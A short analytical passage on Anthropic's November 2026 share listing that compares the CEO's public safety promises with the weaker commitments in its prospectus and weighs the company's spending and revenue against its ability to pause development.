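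When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Zvi found a weaker commitment in the prospectus, where Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but makes the rest of the slowdown depend on the whole industry. The prospectus is the better guide because investors can sue over false statements in it.

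Anthropic will face strong business pressure not to pause. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion over four such quarters. It also has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford to pause for some months while still selling its existing models. But the longer a pause lasted, the more customers would leave for newer models, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its last promise to pause.
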